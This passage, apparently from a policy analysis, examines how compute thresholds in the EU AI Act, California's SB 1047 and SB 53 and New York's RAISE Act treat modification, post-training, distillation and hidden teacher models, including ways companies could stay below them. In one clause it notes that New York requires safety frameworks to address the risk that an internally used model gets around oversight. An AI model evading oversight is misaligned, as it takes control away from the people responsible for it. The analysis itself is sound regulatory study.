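A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses adapt models made by others, and that small modifications should not bring all the duties of a provider. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual test is whether the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

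If the company cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, it uses one-third of 10^25 operations if the original has systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 if it does not. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations.

A company over the limit has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen the effects of such a large modification.

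An earlier draft set a much stricter, fixed limit of roughly 3 × 10^21 operations, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, another law firm's summary. For a model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, the final limit is 3 × 10^25, about ten thousand times as high. The Commission made the limit relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute when the model is larger. That reasoning is correct, but the relative limit produces odd results for the largest models. Another company could use almost 2 × 10^26 operations to modify a model that took 6 × 10^26 to train, and still not meet the test for becoming a provider. A model trained from scratch with the same compute as the modification would be well over both the European and the American thresholds.

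The European Commission set the threshold at one-third because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. The guidelines include no measurements to support this, and Pistillo and Villalobos found a significant effect at less than half that fraction. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach one-third and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

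The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same one-third rule and notes that most fine-tuning will fall below that level. The Commission may also revise the 10^25 threshold itself. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Guidance on modified models is also developing. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes separate answers from the Commission's AI Office, under which responsibility may depend on operational control as well as the extent of the modification.

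### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and the model then goes through 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the reinforcement learning is 22 per cent of the pre-training compute. The legal result depends on who does the reinforcement learning.

| Text | The maker does the reinforcement learning | A different company does it |
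|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Covered if reinforcement learning counts, which the order did not say; the maker reports | Unclear, since neither company used 10^26 operations itself |
| SB 1047 | Uncertain; the separate fine-tuning limit does not apply, because the original was not covered | Probably not covered, and neither company has duties |
| SB 53 | Covered; the maker has the duties | The total is above the threshold, but probably neither company is a frontier developer |
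| AI Act and 2025 guidelines | Presumed to have systemic risk from the start; the maker has the duties | The maker keeps its duties for the original; the second company does not become a provider |

The uncertainty under SB 1047 arises because the bill dealt with fine-tuning in a separate clause, so its 10^26 threshold may have referred only to initial training. But its drafters could have regarded reinforcement learning before release as part of initial training. In that case, the model would have qualified if it cost more than $100 million.

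The difficulty under SB 53 is that it defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. In the example, one company used 9 × 10^25 operations and the other 2 × 10^25, neither enough alone. The words "has used" favour the companies, although a regulator could argue that the total includes the original run, so a company that builds on a model takes on the operations behind it. On the companies' reading, two companies could each contribute 9.9 × 10^25 operations to a model, bringing it to almost twice the threshold, and neither would have any duties for it.

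Two subsidiaries of the same group might even try to divide the training this way. SB 53 adds affiliates together when it measures revenue, but its definition of a frontier developer does not mention them. SB 1047 would have made the arrangement riskier, because it defined a person to include a group acting in concert. A court might well disregard such an obvious division under SB 53 too, but it would have less statutory text to support that decision.

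The European rules have a similar gap at a lower level of compute. If every number in the example is divided by ten, the original model takes 9 × 10^24 operations and the reinforcement learning takes 2 × 10^24. If the maker does all the training, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the maker must notify the Commission. If a different company does the reinforcement learning, that company is under the one-third limit and the maker's model is under the threshold. The duties for systemic risk then apply only if someone shows that the model is among the most capable or the Commission designates it.

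If the second company used 3.1 × 10^24 operations instead, it would become a provider. It would also have to count the original training, because the guidelines include the compute used to produce any parameters that a model starts from. Its total would be 1.21 × 10^25, which is enough to trigger the presumption.

### How much capability post-training adds

These gaps would matter little if post-training always used little compute and added little to a model's abilities. According to Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. In early 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos reported the general view that fine-tuning mostly adjusts a model's existing abilities, although it can considerably improve performance on narrow tasks. In the three families of fine-tuned models they examined, fine-tuning used less than 10 per cent as much compute as the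 original training.

Reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason at length before answering has weakened that view. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training used less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little. The comparison overstates the effect of training alone, because o1 also used more computation to answer each question.

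R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is a clearer example. It scored 10 per cent on a 2024 American mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71 per cent after 8,000 steps. The reinforcement learning took about one-fifth as much compute as pre-training the original model, close to the proportion in the worked example. Mathematics suits this method particularly well because a program can check the answers. The gains may be smaller in subjects where answers can't be checked automatically.

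Developers quickly increased the compute they used for this kind of training. Epoch AI found in 2025 that it had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, reinforcement learning would go from a tenth of pre-training compute to an equal amount in less than half a year, and a law that left out post-training could then miss half of a model's training compute. Growth would have to slow soon afterward, because reinforcement learning would make up most of the total training compute and could grow only about as fast as the total.

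Epoch AI's main objection to a single total is that it gives every operation the same weight. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 1.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is below the American threshold. Another with 1.1 × 10^26 operations of pre-training alone is above it, but would probably be much worse at mathematics and programming. Moving the threshold would not fix this, because the second model would still have the higher total. Giving reinforcement learning more weight might, but nobody knows the right weight, which would depend on the quality of the pre-trained model and change as methods improved.

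Where the law counts pre-training and reinforcement learning equally, as SB 53 does, the threshold gives a developer little extra reason to move compute from the first to the second, but more reason to move it into work that the law doesn't count. Epoch AI gives reward models as one example. Training a good one can require millions of sample answers, and OpenAI researchers partly credited theirs for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Synthetic data is another example. Generating the data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took the equivalent of about 25 per cent of the pre-training compute, although Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and used another 25 per cent of that to generate private synthetic data, the European method would put the total at about 1.13 × 10^26. Under SB 53, the developer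 could argue that the total was still 9 × 10^25.

Even the European method leaves some cases unclear. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a Chinese model, learned partly in practice environments that other models had built, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. The general rule probably covers the computation used to build these environments, but a provider would have to decide how much of it contributed to the model's capabilities.

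### Estimates near the threshold

A European provider may choose its own method of estimating training compute, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used as many as 1.17 × 10^25. With this margin, only an estimate below about 7.7 × 10^24 shows that a model is under the European threshold of 10^25, and only one above about 1.43 × 10^25 shows that it is over.

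Within that range, the provider's choice of method can determine whether it must notify, because that duty depends on the estimate. The provider must use its best judgement and record its assumptions, which limits its freedom to pick whichever method gives a convenient result. Switching to less precise arithmetic does not lower the estimate, because all operations count equally under the guidelines, whatever their precision.

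SB 53's definition sets no margin of error and no method for counting operations. The method matters when developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later, which is common. Repeating all of the forward calculation raises the work from about six operations per parameter for each token to about eight. The hardware then performs 1.2 × 10^26 operations in a run that the usual formula puts at 9 × 10^25. The European guidelines exclude the repeated operations. SB 53 does not specify whether to count them, so the same run could fall on either side of its threshold.

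Outsiders who estimate the total from the hardware must also guess what share of the chips' theoretical speed the developer achieved. The European Commission assumes 50 per cent in its worked examples. At 30 per cent, the same chips would have performed 40 per cent fewer operations.

A developer within a factor of two of a threshold also has to plan for training it has not yet designed. If it pre-trains with half the permitted compute, it crosses the threshold once post-training becomes as large as pre-training, which could happen within a few updates, judging by Epoch AI's growth figures. If it miscalculates, it risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which the Commission has been able to impose since August 2026. Compliance probably costs far less, so a cautious developer would either notify the Commission early or leave much more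 room below the threshold than its best estimate seems to require.

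## Getting more from a training run just below the line

A common defence of compute thresholds is that a developer who trains with less compute gets a worse model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that a developer could lower a model's benchmark scores on purpose without making it less capable, but that using less compute reduces capability, and so risk, for a given architecture (the arrangement of a model's parameters) and training algorithm. How well this protects a threshold depends on how much capability a smaller run loses and how long the methods stay the same.

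### What a smaller run loses

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a scaling law now called Chinchilla, after the model they trained to test it. It predicts a language model's error on new text from the number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D:

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. A and B are constants that the researchers fitted to their data. The last two terms are the avoidable part of the error, and a developer with a fixed amount of compute, C, wants the mix of N and D that makes their sum smallest. With that mix, both terms shrink at the same rate as compute grows. The exponent is (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15:

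avoidable error ∝ C^−0.15

Cutting a run from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to 0.99 × 10^26 therefore raises the avoidable error by 1.6 per cent (a factor of (1.1/0.99)^0.15). Cutting a run from 3 × 10^26 to 10^26 raises the avoidable error by 18 per cent.

These percentages are a poor guide to what a model can do. The best recent evidence on that comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which compared 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It measured scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds across all models, but only 0.47 among major developers' larger models. The table applies both figures to a model that would have scored 80 per cent without the cut.

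| Cut in training compute | Rise in avoidable error | Score after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^26 to 0.99 × 10^26 | 1.6% | 79.4–79.7% |
| 3 × 10^26 to 10^26 | 18% | 73–76% |
| 10^27 to 10^26 | 41% | 64–71% |

Nobody would notice the loss in the top row. The threefold cut is visible, and it could matter more on long tasks, where small failures add up. Suppose a model fails at 1 per cent of steps and a task has 100 steps, all of which must succeed. It finishes 37 per cent of its attempts. If its failure rate rose by 18 per cent, it would finish 31 per cent, and if the rate rose by 1.6 per cent, it would still finish about 36 per cent. (Nothing guarantees that failures rise in step with the avoidable error, so this is only an illustration.)

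In 2024 a team at Epoch AI recovered much of the Chinchilla paper's data from one of its graphs and refitted the law, which gave an exponent for compute of about 0.18 instead of 0.15. With that figure, the small cut raises the avoidable error by 1.9 per cent and the threefold cut raises it by 22 per cent, so the conclusion still holds. A bigger worry is that Chinchilla took only about 6 × 10^23 operations to train, so applying the law at 10^26 means extrapolating more than a hundredfold.

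Heim and Koessler are right, then, that a developer can't cut compute deeply without losing capability. Their argument is much weaker for runs just above the threshold, which need only a small cut. Mertens and colleagues found that, among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile for efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th, after allowing for release date. Some of that gap reflects specialisation and luck, and a developer can't simply choose to reach the 90th percentile, but a 10 per cent cut in compute is trivial compared with differences of that size.

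### Better methods

Heim and Koessler's claim also applies to a fixed training method, and methods keep improving. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a method yields per unit of training compute. If it doubles, a developer can reach the same capability with half the operations.

The Chinchilla law was itself an improvement of this kind. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had published a scaling law that led developers to build models with too many parameters and train them on too little data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency by 2023 to correcting this balance, assuming developers followed the two laws in turn. That gain more than offsets a threefold cut in compute, and it required no new architecture or hardware.

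Better data is probably the largest source of recent gains. Developers remove duplicates and junk, choose a mix of subjects that suits the tasks they care about, and add synthetic data. With fewer useless tokens, a model needs fewer training tokens in total, which lowers D. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates of up to a threefold gain from data selection, though they consider them highly uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes most recent progress to data, partly because model designs have changed too little to explain it.

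Sparse designs reduce N instead. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the parameters belong to separate blocks called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. Only the active parameters count, so a model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion for each token takes about 3.6 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. Using all its parameters for every token would take 5.4 × 10^25, far above the European threshold. But the sparse model would not be as good as the full one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the real gain from sparse designs at about twofold.

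Developers can also make many small improvements to training, such as better ways to adjust the parameters after each batch of text or to keep the numbers inside the model within a stable range. Gundlach and colleagues removed several of these from a small model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same error. Most were worth less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. The separate gains, including the one from moving to the transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models), multiply to 21.7-fold, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. A developer therefore can't estimate the total saving by multiplying the gains reported in separate papers.

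### How quickly progress replaces a cut

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency that range from 3-fold to 60-fold, and some estimates are lower still. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure.

The newest estimate, from October 2026, is on the low side. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli) pools four studies and estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5 times a year. The study with the most weight measures the efficiency of running models, using the prices of open models to track how much computation a model needs to answer science questions at a fixed standard. Tadepalli uses three studies of training mainly as a check. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) estimates only 1.6 times a year, but it holds the data and model size fixed, which leaves out much of what developers improve.

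Comparisons of released models give higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests into one scale, leaves out distilled models, and estimates fourfold to fivefold gains per year from two families of Meta's models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line for each of a series of capability levels, through the models that set new records for reaching that level with the least compute. The median line gives a 16-fold gain per year, and a weighted average gives 60-fold. The author expected a gain of about 20-fold for the following year.

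This last method can give badly wrong estimates when there are few models. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a year, that is an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times. Epoch AI's best guess, after a review of the published estimates, is 10 times a year, including post-training.

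If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, it takes 12 × ln 3/ln g months to make up for a threefold cut:

| Estimate | Yearly gain (range) | Basis | Months to replace a threefold cut (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | Data and model size held fixed | 28 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× (1.5–7.5×) | Four pooled studies, mainly of running models | 14 (7–31) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4–5× (1–10×) | Combined benchmark scores | 8–10 (6 or more) |
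| Epoch AI | 10× (2–50×) | Judgement after a review of estimates | 6 (3–19) |
| MIRI | 20× (2–200×) | Judgement based on record-setting models | 4 (2–19) |

Six to fourteen months seems a fair estimate, though it could be well off in either direction. Making up for a cut from 1.1 × 10^26 to 0.99 × 10^26 takes only two to six weeks. A developer that stays under the threshold eventually reaches the level the larger run would have reached, but it doesn't catch up with its rivals this way, because they are improving too.

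Biden's order set a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023. Even if training efficiency improves by a factor of 2.5 a year, three years of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 16, so a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations then should now take around 6 × 10^24. That is below both the European and American thresholds. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would have to lower a threshold once developers can train dangerous models beneath it.

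Heim and Koessler accept that regulators may need to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but they warn that this would bring many universities and start-ups under the law, because the same efficiency gains put a given capability within their reach. They also think a threshold should fall no faster than training efficiency improves, because society may get better at coping with models of a given capability.

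### Hooker's objection and the defenders' reply

Some critics see these changes as a reason to distrust compute thresholds altogether. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relation between compute and risk is so uncertain, and changes so quickly, that a fixed threshold is likely to fail. Better data and post-training can substitute for compute, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, also cites small models that beat much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

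Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based partly on this essay, adds that thresholds could encourage developers to game the number instead of dealing with risks. Cohere has a commercial interest in how governments regulate models.

The Falcon example is less damaging than it looks, because parameter count doesn't measure compute. Llama 3 8B has about a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with about 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the 6 × N × D formula, it therefore took about a fifth as much compute. It also came out seven months later. Meta released a 70-billion-parameter version on the same day, trained on similar data, and it was better still.

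Defenders of the thresholds reply that the largest runs benefit from the same improvements as the small ones, so the most capable models at any time should still be those with the most compute. Heim and Koessler make this argument about post-training, which they think can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute but rarely lets a model overtake one with far more pre-training. Gundlach and colleagues go further and conclude that progress has favoured developers with more compute. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the older design it replaced grew with scale, but they ran those experiments at tiny scales and extrapolated by several orders of magnitude.

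Mertens and colleagues provide more direct support, attributing 80 to 90 per cent of the leading models' performance to training compute. Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute a major developer needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold in about two years. Their figures for several of the largest models are outside estimates, but compute remained the main factor when they left those models out. They excluded reasoning models, which is a more serious gap. Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

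The relation between compute and capability also seems more stable for some abilities than for others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used several thousand models to estimate the highest scores developers could expect from a given amount of pre-training. It fitted these ceilings to older models and checked them against newer ones. The ceilings held up well on four of six tests but kept rising in mathematics. These results don't fit well with the highest estimates of yearly progress, and they suggest that Hooker's objection is strongest in subjects where post-training has improved fastest.

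Much of the dispute depends on the purpose of the threshold. Compute still ranks models reasonably well, which is enough if lawmakers want to examine the most advanced models, where new dangers are likely to appear first. Transformer defends this use, but explicitly sets aside what to do once dangerous abilities spread to smaller models. Hooker's objection is much stronger if lawmakers want to cover every model that could, say, help someone build a biological weapon, because a model can be far behind the leaders and still have that ability.

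### Small because of the law, or small because the method is good

A developer may keep a training run below a threshold to avoid legal duties, or simply because it doesn't need more compute. Suppose one company wants to train a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations but stops at 9.9 × 10^25 to avoid the duties in California's SB 53. Another company needs a model for its own products that is as good as one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations using last year's methods. If methods have become 2.5 times as efficient, it needs only 6 × 10^25 operations, and it would train the same model even if SB 53 did not exist.

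Only the company that cuts its training run short to stay below the threshold is avoiding the law, and it gives up some capability to do so. Heim and Koessler distinguish such active circumvention from efficiency gains, which they call "natural progress." That distinction describes motive accurately, but a model that stays below the threshold through efficiency is just as exempt. A rule against avoidance could reach the company that cut its run short, if a regulator could prove why it did so, but not the company that trained more efficiently.

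Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a threshold adds to developers' existing reasons to find ways of using less compute. This is plausible for methods that replace operations that count toward the threshold with something else. It is less clear for general efficiency improvements, which developers want with or without a threshold and mostly use to get a better model from the same compute. More efficient methods lead to smaller runs mainly when a developer needs a certain level of capability and has little use for more.

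Runs deliberately shrunk to avoid the threshold should bunch just under it, while runs that need less compute because of better methods could fall anywhere below it. On the earlier cost estimates, shrinking a run is rarely worthwhile if it would otherwise have used more than about 1.5 times the threshold. Roughly two to five months of progress in methods would offset a cut of that size, so within half a year ordinary research probably moves more capability below a fixed threshold than deliberate shrinking does.

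## Distillation and the reuse of trained models

Distillation lets a developer benefit from the computation used to train another model. The developer trains a new model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. The student can acquire abilities that would have taken far more computation to learn from ordinary text. If a law counts only the student's training, it leaves out most of the computation behind those abilities.

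### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In ordinary pre-training, the text supplies a single right answer. If a sentence reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the model's error on the last word depends only on the probability it gave to "Canberra". A good teacher might give 90 per cent to "Canberra", 6 per cent to "Sydney" and almost nothing to "banana". The developer can train the student to match that whole list by minimising

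error = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

Here p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Ordinary pre-training uses the same formula, with p(x) equal to 1 for the token in the text and 0 for every other token. The teacher's probabilities contain more information than one correct token, so the student can learn more from each example.

This method requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model rarely provide in full. A simpler method needs only the teacher's answers. The developer runs the teacher on a large set of questions, keeps the answers that pass some check, and fine-tunes the student on them. Epoch AI classifies this as synthetic data, but many developers also call it distillation.

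Distillation uses computation to train the teacher model, to run it to produce outputs, and to train the student model on those outputs. Epoch AI points out that policies typically count only the computation used to train the student.

### What students gain and lose

In January 2025 DeepSeek published an unusually clear comparison. It had used its reasoning model R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples, and it fine-tuned several smaller models on them, including some from Alibaba's Qwen family. It also put a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model through reinforcement learning without a teacher. The scores are percentages:

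| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

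The 32-billion-parameter student came close to R1 in mathematics and beat the model trained without a teacher on every test. Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them three times, the fine-tuning would have taken only about 4.7 × 10^21 operations, or 0.13 per cent of the compute Alibaba had used to pre-train the base model.

But pre-training these students had already taken a lot of compute. By the 6 × N × D formula, the 32-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to pre-train, roughly as much as R1's base model. DeepSeek's result shows that distillation can transfer a skill with little additional compute to a model that already has good general capabilities.

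Alibaba reported a similar reduction in compute in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 55 to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 processor-hours. Training the same starting model to match a teacher model's probabilities on answers the student had generated raised the score to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 processor-hours.

Meta's Llama 4 models are a larger-scale example. Epoch AI reports that Meta distilled the smaller models from a much larger one called Behemoth. Meta's published figures imply that Behemoth's training used about 5 × 10^25 operations, well above the European threshold, and that Maverick, one of the smaller models, used about 2.2 × 10^24 in its own training, well below it. Maverick scored 80.5 per cent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 82.2 for Behemoth. However, Maverick also learned from about 22 trillion tokens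 of data, and nobody outside Meta knows how well it would have done without Behemoth.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can cut training compute by up to about ten times. The figure is rough, partly because they infer it from models ten times smaller than their teachers, and size is not the same as compute. In one comparison they plot, distillation cut compute by 60 per cent, a 2.5-fold reduction, while another model they cite used 50 times less compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute, according to Epoch AI, but it was tiny by current standards.

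Distilled models lose more of their teacher's ability in some subjects than in others. In DeepSeek's results, the 7-billion-parameter student kept 95 per cent of R1's score on the easier mathematics test, but only 69 per cent in science and 57 per cent in programming. The smallest student did little better in science than random guessing, which would score 25 per cent. A small model can store fewer facts, so it can learn a way of reasoning without the knowledge needed to apply it.

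Student models also tend to do badly on tasks that the teacher's examples did not cover. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style convincingly but closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on such tasks. A student may therefore look closer to its teacher on popular tests than it is in general use.

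### A worked example

With 20 trillion training tokens each, a teacher model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations might have 2.5 trillion active parameters, and a student trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might have about 167 billion.

Running the teacher takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Generating 100 billion tokens of answers for the student takes 5 × 10^23 operations and brings the student's total to 2.05 × 10^25. Supplying probabilities for all 20 trillion of the student's training tokens instead takes 10^26 operations, five times as many as training the student, and brings the total to 1.2 × 10^26.

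No American state law specifies whether the compute used to run a teacher model counts toward the student's total. If the developer runs the teacher alongside the student during training, a regulator could argue that both are part of the training run, which would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^26 operations and make the student a frontier model. The argument is weaker if the developer calculates the teacher's probabilities beforehand and stores them. If the student trains only on the teacher's answers, it is far below the American threshold on any reading of the laws.

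The European Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train a teacher model but include the compute used to generate private synthetic data. They don't mention a teacher's output probabilities, but the compute used to produce them seems to count under the general rule, which covers all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

This matters little for the student in the example, because its own training already exceeds the European threshold of 10^25. It would matter for a student trained with 8 × 10^24 operations. If that student trained on private answers from the same teacher, its total would be 8.5 × 10^24, below the threshold. If the teacher instead supplied probabilities for 20 trillion tokens, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^26, above it.

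Epoch AI notes that Meta "codistilled" Llama 4 Maverick, meaning that Maverick learned from its teacher, Behemoth, while Behemoth was still in training. Producing Behemoth's probabilities for all of Maverick's training tokens would have taken about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, enough to put Maverick above the European threshold. But the same calculations helped to train both models, so a provider could count them as training of the teacher, which the guidelines exclude, while the Commission could count them as a contribution to the student.

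### Who has the duties

The legal position of the 2 × 10^25 student depends partly on who owns the teacher and whether the owner releases it. The table assumes that the student learns from the teacher's answers.

| Teacher | American state laws | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Same company, released | The company is a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report for the teacher, but not for the student | Both models carry the presumption of systemic risk |
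| Same company, kept inside | The company is a frontier developer, but owes no transparency report for either model | The student carries the presumption; the teacher's position is unclear |
| Another company's | The student's developer is not a frontier developer | The student carries the presumption, and its developer must notify the Commission |

Under European law, the Commission could also treat a student model as a version of its teacher when the same company trains both, even if the student's own training compute were below 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines include a provider's later development of a model in that model's lifecycle, and they list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends. But they also start a model's lifecycle at its large pre-training run, so a student with its own such run looks like a separate model.

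If another company owns the teacher, the student's developer may not know how many operations the teacher used to generate its answers. The guidelines count operations used to generate private data and do not limit this rule to the provider's own computers, so the developer would have to estimate the teacher's size, which its owner may keep secret. An error in the estimate would seldom matter when the answers add only 2 or 3 per cent to the total.

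The developer can avoid even this calculation by using answers that someone else has published, since the guidelines exclude publicly accessible synthetic data. Researchers have released large collections of R1's answers for others to use.

A company can also distil a teacher model's abilities into another company's model, as DeepSeek did with Qwen. The one-third test for modified models then applies. DeepSeek's fine-tuning used 0.13 per cent of the original compute, several hundred times too little to make DeepSeek the provider of the modified model. Distillation is probably the best evidence that the one-third test can miss an important change in capability.

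### A teacher that never goes on sale

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never markets it, and sells only a student model that falls below it. They call the teacher an "Incognito" model. They add that whether this works depends on how thoroughly regulators verify compute reports and whether regulators look for models that companies use only internally.

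The plan would mostly fail under the American laws for a large company, because the company's duties begin with training rather than release. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, requires the company's safety framework to cover the risks of using frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to describe how the company protects unreleased models from theft (New York State Senate, 2026). The company's regular risk summaries and incident reports to the state would also have to cover an unreleased teacher model. California's SB 53 takes the same approach.

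The company avoids the transparency report because the act defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. It therefore publishes no summary of risk assessments for the teacher, or for the student, which isn't a frontier model. The definition of catastrophic risk has a similar gap. It requires an incident in which a frontier model does something dangerous, so harm that the student causes by itself isn't covered.

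A start-up below the revenue line is exempt from more requirements. It could spend a billion dollars of investors' money on a hidden teacher model without having to give the state a framework or summaries. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July, would narrow this gap by setting the revenue line for large developers at $50 million over three years, combined with at least $1 billion of spending on AI development.

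The plan works better in Europe, at least on paper. The AI Act defines a provider as someone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market, so a company could argue that it is not the provider of a teacher model it never sells. The guidelines limit this argument, because they count a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service for others.

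Distilling the student could count as such a process, because without the teacher the product would be worse or would not exist. The company could reply that customers use only the student, and that it could delete the teacher without interrupting the service. The Commission leaves such questions to case-by-case assessment. If the company's argument succeeds, it has no duties for the teacher, and the student is presumed to carry systemic risk only if its own compute total exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still designate a student below that threshold.

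### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025) originally addressed distillation directly. The version Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in March of that year defined a frontier model in two ways. The first definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The second covered any model that a developer produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to a model of the first kind, regardless of the new model's cost.

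The version that passed in June 2025, also published by the New York State Senate, limited the clause to students whose final training run cost more than $5 million. It defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". At $100 million for 10^26 operations, the student in the worked example would have cost $20 million, so it would have been a frontier model even if its developer had hidden the teacher. The developer would have needed a safety protocol before releasing the student.

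The clause had several weaknesses. At that price, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 operations, and it would buy more as computing got cheaper, so larger and larger students would have fallen outside the clause. A developer could argue that a weaker student did not have "similar or equivalent" capabilities. The teacher also had to qualify by its own compute and cost, so a model distilled from a student would not have been covered. The duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, which left out most companies that distilled another company's model.

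Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 repealed the original article and replaced it with one modelled on California's law. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendments removed the distillation clause and the cost test.

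Hochul's quoted objection doesn't single out distillation. The simplest explanation for the repeal is that California's law had no distillation clause. The repealed rule would have covered the student model in the example, and New York now relies on duties attached to the teacher model. The federal FRONTIER Act would not restore the rule. It would let officials raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, so they could not set a lower threshold for distilled models.

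### Enlarging and shrinking trained models

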